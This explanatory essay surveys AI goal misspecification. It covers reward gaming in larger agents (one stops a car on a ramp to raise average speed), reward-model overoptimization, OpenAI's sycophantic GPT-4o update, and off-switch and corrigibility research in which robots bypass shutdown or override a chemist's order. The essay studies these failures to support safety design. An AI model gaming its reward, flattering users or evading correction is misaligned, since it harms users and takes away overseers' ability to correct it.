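The person could instead revise the goal at regular intervals. Revision alone doesn't guarantee a good result, since the machine could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next review. It helps if the machine changes the world slowly relative to how often she reviews the goal, and never wastes resources. The person must also name the attributes that currently bring her the most value per unit of resource. In the table, these are revenue and engagement until all four numbers reach 5. She should then stop the machine.

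The third remedy combines the other two. At each review, she names the attributes that bring her the most and the least value per unit of resource, and the machine leaves the rest unchanged. This leads to the best possible outcome, but like the second remedy, it assumes she knows what matters most to her each time and can state it correctly.

A goal can also be wrong because it includes too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a goal that gives a small reward to a step that is useful only for reaching the real aim, much as a person saving for a house might come to value the savings themselves. In its main example, reaching the aim brings a large reward and then a long stretch with none, while the intermediate step brings a small reward for as long as the machine stays there. A machine that maximises its average reward therefore stays at the intermediate step and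 never reaches the aim.

### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a wrong goal. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave too little weight to something that mattered, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road in the traffic simulation. They then trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward.

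In one traffic test, the true aim was short journeys, but the reward was high average speed. Smaller neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. If 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average is 28.5. If all 20 drive at 27 so that the last one can merge, the average is 27. The larger networks therefore earned more reward, even though the stopped car's passengers were stuck on the ramp.

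Larger networks did worse on the true aim with five of the nine rewards, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In most cases the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated, even for the trained agents, so checking the correlation would have reassured a designer.

Greater capability did not always make results worse. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also got higher game scores, because they flew better. The count of five also depends on whose aim is treated as the true one. The insulin reward measured only health risk, while Pan and colleagues took the cost to a poorer patient as the true aim. Larger networks used more insulin but lowered the risk, and many patients would prefer that outcome.

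The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their behaviour with that of a trusted, moderately good agent. Every detector did about as well as random guessing on at least one task.

### A true reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the same problem in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimised language models against the smaller models. They then measured the true reward with the large model.

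They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward followed

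d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α measures the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the errors catch up with it. In the best-of-n case, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
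| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a preference for longer answers may work on that data but fail on other answers.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same d. A common precaution is to penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on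 their settings.

Fresh labels should help, according to Gao and colleagues' formula. If designers split the training into k rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final true reward should rise by βd ln k, provided α and β stay the same. This assumes the labels are right. The experiment treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people really want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

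These experiments used old models from the GPT-3 family, but later work found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates performance to the amounts of both optimisation and preference data. Its law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in tests where a 70-billion-parameter judge model labelled data for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

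All three studies used another model in place of human judges. Their results are good evidence for the shape of the curve, but a company can't use them to predict when further optimisation will start to make its newest system worse at doing what people actually want.

### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

In April 2025, OpenAI, which had far more data than these researchers, misjudged a reward. It released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

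OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse.

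A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 from user feedback. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the answer's total is −0.4, so training discourages flattery. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the total is +0.2, so training encourages it. OpenAI has not said how much each change contributed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

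The company had several chances to notice:

- Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

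OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence, namely thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, both training and the trial will favour it. The testers' impressions were vague but came from a different source. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

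OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try some updates on volunteers first. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

### When a machine has a reason to accept correction

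OpenAI could correct GPT-4o by restoring an older version. Correction would be harder if the system could interfere with the process. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that is trying to do what a person wants would leave its off switch alone. The robot has a plan worth U to the person, but it is uncertain about U. It can bypass her and act immediately, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the plan and wait for her to either let it continue or switch it off.

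Let π(U) be the probability that she lets a plan of value U go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. If she always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, because she stops only the harmful plans. Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −20, and she makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability:

| Robot's probability that the plan is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is still better |
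|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | none |

A robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has good reason to wait for that person's decision, even if the person is rather unreliable, while a confident robot has reason to bypass anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that bypassing someone can be right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that knows too little about what the person wants can't choose useful plans. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, and they leave the case of a mis-specified model to later work.

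### When the error is outside the uncertainty

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers that case. A robot must choose between a cautious action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The robot doesn't know θ and learns about it from the human's orders. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

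The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. With probability 5%, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. This loss outweighs everything else, so the best average result any human strategy can achieve is −1.05.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The robot treats an order to shut down as evidence about θ, but it prefers to carry on for either value. It is uncertain about θ but not about the formula, which contains the error, so no evidence can correct it, just as no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

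Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. Suppose the plan in the off-switch table is harmful, but the robot puts the probability of harm at 1%. If it also believes the human errs 5% of the time, it will bypass her.

A robot hard-coded to shut down on command does better. The human can order the cautious action and then a shutdown. A sound robot takes the cautious action and gets a value of 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action, reaches the point where the switch works, and stops with a value of 0. The average value is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid that point, it will, and the losses return. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot switch off. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial gain.

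Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the robot's beliefs are wrong. His argument doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which assumes that those beliefs are properly specified.

### Obeying orders or inferring what they mean

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a person sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot with a correct model of her can learn what she wants and do better on average than one that follows every order. Once it has learned enough, it obeys her only when her order is the best one.

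This advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something the chemist cares about. Suppose a laboratory robot's model of her preferences includes only yield. She orders a run at 60 °C because the reaction produces a toxic gas at 95 °C. Concern for yield can't explain her order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and runs the reaction at 95 °C. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a purely obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than a purely obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

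They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it fits its model to that order alone and checks whether the model would have led it to choose the same action. A model with the right features can fit nearly any sensible order in this way. If the robot's model often can't, it probably lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

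Carey objects that the test relies on the rest of the robot's model. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will appear to predict the human's orders perfectly and pass the test. It will then choose the bad action every time, so if the good action is to shut down, it will never do so.

Carey argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the robot's prior and reward are badly wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or evade the module. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

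Researchers have since disagreed about how far to rely on a robot's uncertainty about its goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable for a robot to treat shutdown as evidence about its goal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts Carey's point that badly specified uncertainty can leave a system resistant to correction, and suggests experiments with other mechanisms. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) partly defends relying on uncertainty. It proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Uncertainty is then necessary but not sufficient, and the paper's example assumes a prior that the human and the robot both know, which the paper calls unlikely in practice.

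*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is closer to Carey's approach. It considers settings where the agent has an off action and a way to tamper with its own reward, and proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every such setting. It therefore proposes separate safety rewards that always take priority over the task, so that no gain on the task can justify resisting shutdown. Designers would have less to specify correctly, but would still have to define which actions count as tampering or catastrophe.
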